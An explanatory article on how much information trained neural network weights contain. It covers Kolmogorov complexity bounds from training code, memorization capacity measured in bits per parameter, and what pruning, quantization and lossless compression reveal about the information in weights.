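# Measuring how much information trained neural network weights contain

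## Why the length of the training code does not settle the question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image, a piece of text or a chess position, combines it with the weights through multiplication and addition, and typically outputs a set of probabilities, such as 80% cat and 15% dog. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction lowers a penalty called the loss. When training stops, only the weights remain. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) start from this observation in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* and find that even defining the information in those weights, let alone measuring it, takes some care.

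A good measure would be useful. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Requential Coding* that a short enough description of a trained model can guarantee how well it does on new data, limit how much it can have memorized, and show how much there was to learn in the data.

The length of a network's training program and the size of its weight file are both easy to measure, but they differ greatly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that hold the knowledge of what those objects look like. They argue that most of the information in a working model comes from the world. Nobody is born knowing that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them, and no simple rule generates such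 facts, so a system that knows them must have stored them. On this account, the code can be short because it only specifies how to learn, but it takes many weights to store what the network learns about a complicated world.

That works well for photographs but badly for networks trained without any data from the world. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Bits, codes and programs

A code length is the number of bits a stated scheme needs to transmit an object so that a receiver can rebuild it. If sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution P over the possible messages, the scheme with the shortest average length uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for message x. A message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a near-certain one takes almost none. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the theorem behind this in *Algorithmic Information Theory*: no uniquely decodable code has an average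 length below the average of −log₂ P(x), and a real code can come within one bit of that average.

Cross-entropy, the loss that language models and image classifiers usually train on, is the same quantity. If a model gives a probability of 1/4 to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is 2 bits. Training software often reports the loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The model's total loss over a dataset is therefore the size of the dataset after compressing it with the model's predictions.

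Entropy is the average code length under the best code. It is 1 bit per flip for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code built for another. The fair-coin code uses 1 bit per flip on the biased coin instead of 0.47, so the KL divergence is about 0.53 bits.

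These definitions all assume a probability distribution, but a trained network is one particular list of numbers. The definitions come from Shannon's theory, which is of little use for measuring the information in a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source that can emit only two messages carries at most 1 bit, even if each message is an enormously complicated text.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program runs. A string of 10,000 ones has a tiny K because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π also have a tiny K because a short program can compute them. A record of 10,000 fair coin flips almost certainly has a K of about 10,000 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of those records has a program more than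 10 bits shorter than the record.

K has two drawbacks. It depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every x. Also, no program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. That program would need only some fixed code and the digits of m, so for large m it would be far shorter than m bits. Yet it would print a string that no program shorter than m bits can print, which is a contradiction. In practice, one can only bound K from above by finding a program that prints x, such as a zip file of x together with its decompressor.

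Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best model is the one that minimizes the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. A code that sends the model first and then the data encoded with it is called a two-part code. For 10,000 flips of the nine-in-ten coin, such a code uses about 14 bits for the number of heads, which is the pattern, and about 4,700 more for the flips themselves, which are noise. Sending the flips raw takes 10,000 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a table of astronomical observations, which splits into the law of gravity with its settings and the measurement error. Trained weights presumably contain both kinds of bits mixed together, and nothing in the file marks which are which.

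### What the training code does bound

Training is a computation, so its inputs determine its output. Call the code A (this includes the architecture, the learning rule and the number of steps), the data D, and the seed s. The seed is a short number from which a pseudorandom generator produces the starting weights and any later random choices. Now build a program that prints the final weights w. It contains the shortest program for A, the shortest program for D, the seed written out, and a few fixed instructions for running the first on the other two. The shortest program for w cannot be longer than this one, so

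K(w) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + |s| + c

where |s| is the length of the seed and c is a constant that covers the fixed instructions and the choice of language. This is a case of a general rule, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c: a deterministic procedure adds at most its own length. The derivation assumes that a second run gives the same weights down to the last bit. Large runs on parallel hardware often fail that test, because rounding errors depend on the order in which processors finish, and the program would then also need a record of the discrepancies.

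The size of the weight file is also an upper bound on the information in the weights, though a cruder one. The training bound is informative only when it is smaller than that size.

For a model trained on internet text, the bound is valid but usually too loose to be useful. Suppose a model has a billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 2 GB in total, and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The scaling law that Finzi and colleagues use for language has a minimum loss of 1.69 nats (about 2.4 bits) per token, however large the model or dataset. At that rate, the text takes up roughly 300 GB even when compressed with an excellent predictor. K(D) might be lower, since nobody can rule out a shorter description, but on this estimate the bound is about 150 times the size of the weight file.

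AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any outside game data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from random weights and was given the rules of each game and very little else, such as the typical number of legal moves, which was used to set how much it experimented. The network learned to predict who would win from a position and which moves a search through the continuations would favor, and each improved version then played the next games. The chess run took 700,000 training steps over nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialized processors generating 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against it.

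When D is empty, the bound becomes much smaller. Finzi and colleagues observe that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes. The learning algorithm is a short program, and a seed might be 64 bits. The network has tens of millions of parameters, which take up tens of megabytes at 16 bits each. If a compact implementation fits in 100 kilobytes, which is a modest assumption, the bound is hundreds of times smaller than the file size.

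The complexity of the world can't explain what AlphaZero learned, because AlphaZero trained only on games against itself. It found and regularly played each of the twelve most popular human openings, all of which were in some sense already implied by the rules. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a puzzle for existing theories. They think it is clearly wrong to say that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, yet both Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's appear to imply that it did. Even perfect play needs only a short program, which can search every continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move, though its running time is exponential in the size of the board. Lillicrap and Kording make the related point that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position at a glance.

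The shortest program for AlphaZero's weights may need to execute the entire training run, all 44 million games, before it prints anything, so a short program can produce a long and useful result. Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program but ignores its running time. Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose in response, limits the running time.

### Three networks with the same file size

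Three hypothetical networks illustrate the problem. Each has a billion 16-bit parameters, so each fills a 2 GB file. The first is untrained and still has its starting weights. The second has learned labels for a million images, each label drawn uniformly at random from 1,000 categories. The third has learned a board game by self-play, as AlphaZero did.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on random labels. They started with a standard image classifier with 1.65 million parameters and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. The network learned 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on new images, where guessing gives 10%. The same network trained on the true labels with the same settings scored 85.75% on new images. On ImageNet, which has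 over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

The file size is 2 GB in all three cases, and compressing the files does not help much. Qiu and colleagues point out that a billion-parameter model trained on a handful of examples must have a short description, yet its weights are hard to compress. They are typically neither mostly zero nor reducible to a few underlying patterns, and one can lower their precision only so far before the outputs change. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) attributes this difficulty to random information left over from the starting weights and from the randomness of training.

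Kolmogorov complexity does separate the three networks. The untrained network can be described by a seed and the code that expands it. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) similarly describes a randomly drawn set of weights by the seed and the number of draws. A description of the self-play network also includes the rules and the training code. The random-label network's complexity even has a lower bound if the network has learned every label. Anyone who has the images and the weights can read off the labels, so the weights must contain at least as many bits as the labels, up to a constant. A million labels at log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits each make about 10 million bits.

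| Network | Weight file | Kolmogorov complexity of the weights | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2 GB | tens of thousands of bits at most | none |
| Self-play | 2 GB | under a million bits, if the code fits in 100 kB | expert play |
| Random labels | 2 GB | at least 10 million bits | recites a million arbitrary labels |

This order is unhelpful because it puts the expert player next to the untrained network and ranks the network that is useless on new images highest.

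The order also depends on where the random numbers come from. If the starting weights come from physical noise instead of a seeded generator, the untrained network's information content jumps to most of its 16 billion bits, but the network behaves no differently. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) similarly observes that a randomly initialized model has high complexity, while the function it computes may be quite simple. If the random labels come from a seeded generator, the guarantee of 10 million bits disappears, again with no visible change in the network.

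Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the function the network computes, so one could measure the information in the function instead. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) does this by using the shortest program that computes the same function as the network. This removes much of the leftover noise, but it doesn't help with AlphaZero, because a program that runs the training and then applies the result also computes the function, and it is just as short as the one that produces the file.

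Achille and colleagues reject the raw coding length of the weights for a more practical reason: only a small subset of the weights matters. If disturbing a weight leaves the loss unchanged, that weight holds no information about the task, whatever value the file stores for it. But information about the task is a different quantity from file size, and it helps to keep the two separate.

A measure can capture three different quantities. The first is how much information weights of this number and precision could store, and here the three networks should tie. The second is how much the network learned. The untrained network should score zero, and a memorized label counts for as much as a piece of chess knowledge. The third is how much of what the network learned is reusable structure that would help on new inputs. The self-play network should score high on this, and the random-label network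 should score close to zero, apart from whatever it learned about images in general.

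## How many bits a parameter can store

Weights can't store more bits than the weight file contains, but experiments are needed to find how close training comes to that limit. Researchers usually measure memorization capacity, the most bits of random training data that a network can store, generally given per parameter.

### The test on random strings

The test uses strings whose information content the experimenters know exactly. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, generate sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token uniformly and independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Earlier tokens don't help predict later ones, so a model that hasn't been trained on these sequences needs at least 704 bits on average to encode each one.

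A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, then trains on the same set of sequences over and over. Afterwards, the experimenters add up its loss on each sequence. This gives ℓ(x), the code length of sequence x under the trained model. If ℓ(x) has fallen to 100 bits, the weights must be supplying the other 604. Over the whole set,

stored bits = Σ max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

The zero keeps sequences that the model predicts worse than chance from counting as negative storage. As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 sequences that the model was not trained on, and found savings of less than 0.25 bits per sequence.

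A network may store all of a small set and still have unused capacity, so the experimenters repeat the training on larger and larger sets until the number of bits stored levels off. In one of Tan's experiments, a network with 197,000 trainable parameters stored 620,000 bits of a 1.4-million-bit set, 620,000 of a 2.9-million-bit set and 653,000 of a 5.8-million-bit set. Its capacity was therefore a little over 3 bits per parameter.

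Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *How much do language models memorize?* and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for transformers built like OpenAI's GPT models. They trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from models with up to about 20 million, each trained for a million steps. They used the largest models to test a related prediction about how easily an outsider can tell whether a given text was in the training data. If the figure holds at larger sizes, a billion-parameter network can store about 450 MB of random data in its 2 GB file.

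Morris and colleagues also ran the test at two levels of precision. They measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. The 16 extra bits per parameter added about a third of a bit of capacity. If the number format set the limit, doubling its bits should have nearly doubled capacity. The limit seems to come from how much information training can store in the weights and how much the network can retrieve.

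All of these figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more. Training for longer with an existing method can also raise the figure. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly.

### Memorization in real text

Storage is harder to measure with real text, because a model can predict much of a sentence that was not in its training data. A short code length may mean that the model stored the sentence, or only that it learned the general patterns of English.

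To separate the two, Morris and colleagues use a reference model to represent the general patterns in the data. Unintended memorization is the code length of a text under the reference model minus its code length when both the reference and trained models are available. In practice, the researchers take the latter to be the shorter of the two models' code lengths. If a sentence takes 120 bits under the reference model and 90 under the trained model, the unintended memorization is 30 bits. If it takes 130 bits under the trained model, the unintended memorization is zero. For random strings, the uniform distribution is a perfect reference, so the capacity test doesn't require a second model.

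The researchers then trained networks on increasingly large samples of FineWeb, a collection of web text. Unintended memorization rose until it filled the network's capacity, then fell as the network began to generalize. This is probably because a network without room for every sentence can save more bits by learning what the sentences have in common. Random strings have nothing in common, so memorization of them levels off instead of falling. The loss on new text rose as the dataset grew, then began to fall near the point where memorization peaked, a pattern known as double descent.

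The result depends on the choice of reference. With a weak reference model, ordinary knowledge of English would count as memorization.

### Facts instead of random strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models store. They invented between 10,000 and 10 million people, gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these into short English biographies. The number of possible values for each attribute determines how much information it contains. A university chosen from a list of 300 contains 8.2 bits, a birth date about 16, and all six attributes together 47.6. The name adds between 4 and 14 bits, depending on the number of people. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines it.

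Allen-Zhu and Li scored only the words that carry these facts, and subtracted the model's remaining loss on them. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at 2 bits per parameter or slightly more, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. After some fine-tuning, the networks could also answer questions about the people in the biographies, which shows they had not merely memorized the text.

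Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely changed the capacity, so the facts fill a quarter of the file at that precision. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

Three studies from 2026 widen the range. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest transformer that could recall a set of random facts without error. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured how many random labels a small transformer can store, as part of a study of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fit its training data.

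| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | random tokens | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
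| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |

Song and Ye's low figure is due in large part to their training settings. They used dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Both discourage memorization. The networks were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. The measurement counted only each example's label, about 7 bits, and not what the network stored to tell the examples apart. Unlike Tan's formula, theirs has no floor at zero, so a confident wrong answer can cancel out many correct ones. The 0.785 is best read as a calibration for one training recipe, which is how Song and Ye use it.

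Nguyen and colleagues presented some strings far more often than others, with frequency proportional to 1/rank. In their longer runs, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that 40 presentations are too few to fill a network. The scoring is also coarse, because a string counts as 100 stored bits once the model predicts 90% of its digits correctly, and as zero before that. At 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain per digit, so a string that has just passed the threshold may be little more than half stored.

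It is less clear why models store fewer bits per parameter when trained on facts than on random tokens. The English sentences that express the facts may also take up capacity, but Basareh and colleagues still found about 2 bits per parameter using bare triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with random contents and no sentences. They also required perfect recall, which probably lowers the figure, so their result doesn't rule out that explanation.

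In their study, the number of bits per parameter depends heavily on which parameters are counted. The main result is that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This looks far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of trainable numbers for every entity. The largest dataset has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The rest of the network has only 4,617 parameters, so each would have to store about 150 bits. No 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold that much, so most of the information must be in the embedding table, which makes up 99% of all parameters. Counting all the parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter.

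Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. The same arithmetic applies here. Even if each fact is a single yes or no, the parameters must hold N bits in total, or about √N bits each, so their precision must grow with the dataset. At a fixed precision, capacity can't grow faster than the number of parameters.

How much a parameter can store also depends on where it is in the model. Developers often fine-tune a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters each. Adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter. Adapters on the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter.

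How much an adapter can store also depends on the frozen model it is attached to. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 2.80 bits per parameter on a pretrained model but only 0.71 on a randomly initialized one. The random model's outputs were so small that it could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When the researchers added one trainable number that scaled the outputs, the figure rose to 3.23, higher than for the pretrained model with the same addition. The low figure was therefore due to the small outputs rather than the adapter's capacity.

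### Capacity and content

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. If a parameter holds only a few bits, a model that knows very many obscure facts must have very many parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions, and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token.

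Li then used the fitted line to estimate the parameter counts of models of undisclosed size. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, that range is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Refusing to answer also makes a model look smaller than it is. The method estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the newer Opus 4.8, a drop that Li attributes to more frequent refusals. More fundamentally, the line describes how much models of a given size usually know, so the method assumes that developers trained the unknown model in a broadly similar way.

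That assumption matters because two networks with the same capacity can store very different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for over 4 million bits. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers, stored about 193 bits specific to those 2,000 examples. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which rewards the model's own correct attempts, stored about 57 bits and reached about the same accuracy. In a second task, they planted secret two-digit codes in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in these codes, while GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so rarely earned a reward.

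Other training data can also reduce how many facts a network stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, storage of the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 presentations. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the drop to twofold, although the network and its capacity were the same. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that in real language models, structured knowledge and regularization leave a budget for random facts that is orders of magnitude below the parameter count. The junk-text experiment is consistent with this argument.

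Spare capacity doesn't lead a network to memorize, either. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some had more than enough estimated capacity to memorize every training answer, yet learned the general rule without memorizing first. A network can also learn something reusable from noise. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their random strings with new ones halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The networks had become better at memorizing, a skill that a count of stored bits doesn't include, and the largest could store some new strings after a single presentation.

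At 3.6 bits per parameter, each of the three networks from the previous section, with a billion parameters each, would have a capacity of 3.6 billion bits. The untrained network has stored no training data. The random-label network needs about 10 million bits to store its labels, or 0.3% of its capacity. The test can't measure how much the self-play network learned, because it requires data whose information content is known in advance, and nobody knows how many bits expert play contains.

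## Pruning, quantizing and compressing the finished weights

Compression needs only the finished network, unlike a memorization test. If someone can shrink a 2 GB network to 100 MB without making it worse, then some network that performs as well as the original has a code length of at most 100 MB.

Pruning and quantization are lossy, so they produce a different network that performs about as well as the original. The compressed size bounds the code length of that network's weights, but not necessarily of the original weights. A lossless method, such as zip compression, does bound the code length of the original weights because it recovers them exactly. The bound from a lossy method also depends on how much extra loss the experimenter accepts and on which data the loss is measured.

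### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The receiver then needs the values and positions of the remaining weights. If k of N weights remain, there are N!/(k!(N − k)!) possible sets of positions, so specifying one takes log₂(N!/(k!(N − k)!)) bits. For large layers this is close to N × H(k/N) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which take 16 million bits to store at 16 bits each. If 10% of the weights remain after pruning, their values take 1.6 million bits. Recording which weights remain takes about 0.47 bits per weight, the same as recording a flip of a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten, or about 469,000 bits for the whole layer.

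| What the sender transmits | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 16,000,000 | 0 | 16,000,000 |
| 10% of weights at 16 bits | 1,600,000 | 469,000 | 2,069,000 |
| 10% of weights at 4 bits | 400,000 | 469,000 | 869,000 |
| 0.1% of weights at 16 bits | 16,000 | 11,400 | 27,400 |
| 100 whole output units at 16 bits | 1,600,000 | 460 | about 1,600,000 |

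At 4 bits per value, the positions of the remaining weights take more bits to store than their values. Removing whole units means the positions take almost no bits, but it usually damages the network more than removing the same number of scattered weights.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed an early rule for choosing which weights to remove. At the end of training, the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero. Deleting a weight w then raises the loss by about ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. Even a large weight can be unimportant if h is small. They repeatedly deleted the weights with the smallest estimated increase in loss and retrained the network, which cut the number of parameters in a digit-recognition network by a factor of four.

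In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, from 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. On small image datasets, subnetworks with 10–20% of the weights, and sometimes fewer, matched the accuracy of the full network. The same subnetworks did worse when they started from new random values.

The experiment shows that most of the weights are unnecessary even during training, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to send the trained values. The sender could describe the starting network with a very short code, consisting of a seed that regenerates the starting values and the positions of the remaining weights. To get the trained values, however, the receiver would have to repeat the training and would need the data for that.

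### Lower precision and fewer dimensions

Quantization rounds each weight to one of n allowed values, so each weight takes log₂ n bits. *Deep Compression*, a 2015 paper by Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally, combined pruning and quantization with Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter codes. It reduced AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, from 240 MB to 6.9 MB without a loss of accuracy. That is less than one bit per original weight, including the bits that record the positions of the weights left after pruning.

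In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) quantized language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to find the smallest number of allowed weight values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, later versions of a model needed more values, so by this measure their weights held more information. The number of values rose in step with the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens.

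Factorization replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. If the product of a 4,096 × 512 matrix and a 512 × 4,096 matrix is close enough to the original, it can be stored as 4.2 million numbers. This works best when a few directions account for most of the matrix. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values (the singular values are the matrix's strengths in its different directions) divided by the largest squared singular value. A low stable rank should make a matrix easy to factorize. For attention layers in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 language models, compressed with a method that takes typical inputs into account, the stable rank times the fraction of parameters kept predicted the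 loss of accuracy with a correlation of up to 0.89. For plain factorization across all layers, the best formula reached a correlation of only 0.28.

Another approach restricts training from the start. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, from 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues set the weights to

w = w₀ + Pz

where w₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of d trainable numbers. They increased d until the network reached 90% of its usual performance, and called that value the intrinsic dimension. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, it was about 750. A seed can regenerate both w₀ and P, so the code consists of the seed, a few instructions and 750 numbers. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up 3 kB, compared with about 800 kB for the full set of weights.

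The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning can be even smaller. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues that 200 trainable numbers are enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with over 300 million parameters, to 90% of full performance on one task. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 800 bytes, but a receiver would also need the pretrained model to use them. Urdshals and colleagues note that it is unclear how this number relates to the complexity of the pretrained model.

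This approach requires training a new network inside the subspace, so it can't compress a network already trained in the usual way.

### How noise counts as information

Lossless compression saves little on trained weights because most of their bits look random. The bfloat16 format, which many language models use, stores each weight as 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits for its rough size and 7 mantissa bits for its finer digits. Most weights have similar sizes, so the exponent has low entropy, which Xu puts at only 2 to 3 bits. The sign adds about 1 bit and the mantissa 6 to 7. Xu gives the total as roughly 10 to 12 bits per weight, although these parts add up to 9 to 11. Xu uses these figures to motivate the study, and they are not among its main measurements.

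Even 10 bits is nearly three times the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found transformers could memorize. Most of the difference is probably noise. Starting weights are commonly drawn at random from a bell curve, and such numbers have about 2.5 bits of exponent entropy when stored in bfloat16. Adding 1 bit for the sign and almost 7 for the mantissa brings the total to about 10.5 bits per weight, so an untrained network measures about the same as a trained one.

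An untrained network predicts no better than chance, so setting all its weights to zero barely changes the loss. Lossy compression can therefore reduce it to almost nothing, which is correct because the network has learned nothing. In a trained network, however, the compressor keeps any noise that it can't separate from what the network learned.

As a result, the bound tends to grow with the number of parameters. Suppose networks of every size tolerate pruning to 10% of their weights and rounding to 4 bits. By the count above, they take up 0.87 bits per original weight, which is 870 million bits for a billion parameters and 8.7 billion bits for ten billion. These totals would be the same even if both networks had learned only the million random labels from the earlier example, which take 10 million bits. Larger networks can often tolerate heavier compression, and a better method might find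 a much shorter code, but we can't tell from the bound alone how much shorter.

Some researchers try to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights directly. The block decomposition method uses an existing table, built by running huge numbers of very small programs and counting how often each small pattern came out. Patterns that come out often are simple, in the sense that short programs produce them. To score a matrix of zeros and ones, the method cuts it into 4 × 4 blocks, adds up the table values of each distinct block, and adds the logarithm of the number of times each one occurs.

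In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) applied this to small digit classifiers whose weights have only two possible values, training 200 networks of each size. The complexity score fell along with the training loss. In a mid-sized network, its correlation with the loss was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the entropy of the same blocks. Its advantage over entropy shrank as the networks grew, and disappeared on random images with random labels.

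The advantage shrinks because only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks exist, which is a serious problem for large networks. A random matrix with a billion entries contains nearly all of these blocks about a thousand times each, so its score is only a few million bits, although its Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly close to a billion bits. The formula counts the bits needed to record how often each block occurs, but not those needed to record where. The score is therefore not an upper bound on complexity for large matrices.

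In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) extend the method to ordinary weights. They round the weights, split them into bit-planes (the leading bits of all weights, then the second bits, and so on), score each plane separately, and divide the total by the score of random weights. Training lowered this ratio, to about 5% in the largest of four small image classifiers. The ratio rose again when a network began to overfit. In five larger image models with 16 bit-planes, only the top five planes showed a meaningful reduction, while the lower ones looked random. This fits the finding that rounding the weights to between 4 and 6 bits reduced these models' accuracy only slightly.

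The rounding might cause some of the fall. If a few weights grow large and stretch the range of allowed values, most of the others will round to a few values in the middle, which makes the top planes very regular.

Complexity falls during training in this study but rises in the Pythia models because the two studies measure different things. The block method treats random weights as maximally complex and measures how regular they become. Urdshals and colleagues measure how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low, and an untrained network needs hardly any precision. Only this second measure resembles a measure of how much the network has learned.

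### What pruning removes first

Compression can also show which kinds of knowledge a network can lose with the least damage. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) examines directions in weight space, meaning combinations of weights that change together. Disturbing the weights that store one memorized passage sharply raises the loss on that passage but hardly changes the average loss over many texts, because each passage depends on different directions. Directions that many inputs share have a much larger effect on the average.

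Researchers removed the directions with the lowest average curvature from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with a source text, 74% to 86% on questions answered from memory, 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy math, and only 3% to 16% on reciting memorized passages. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the names of company CEOs but barely changed for common facts, such as the largest city in a country.

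The decline in math seems to come from calculation more than from reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260.

Optimal Brain Damage also scores weights by their average curvature. Such methods will tend to discard rare knowledge first, because it contributes little to the average loss. This sometimes helps, as it did when Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the random label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

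A pruned model that answers a question wrongly may still contain the information needed to answer it. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, a method that discards small weights that act on weak inputs. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The original model had answered some of the Swahili questions correctly in both open and multiple-choice form. On 39% of these, the pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer produce the answer in open form.

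In these cases, across all languages, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking. Over nine languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its most likely token. When it could make ten varied attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%, so the pruned model evidently still contained much of the information. Bengali and Telugu were exceptions, since ten attempts recovered only 12% of the answers that the pruned model had missed in those languages.

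Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) found that pruning hurts these models more than it hurts ordinary language modeling. They attribute this partly to standard pruning methods, which are designed to preserve a network's response to the prompt, while a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own output.

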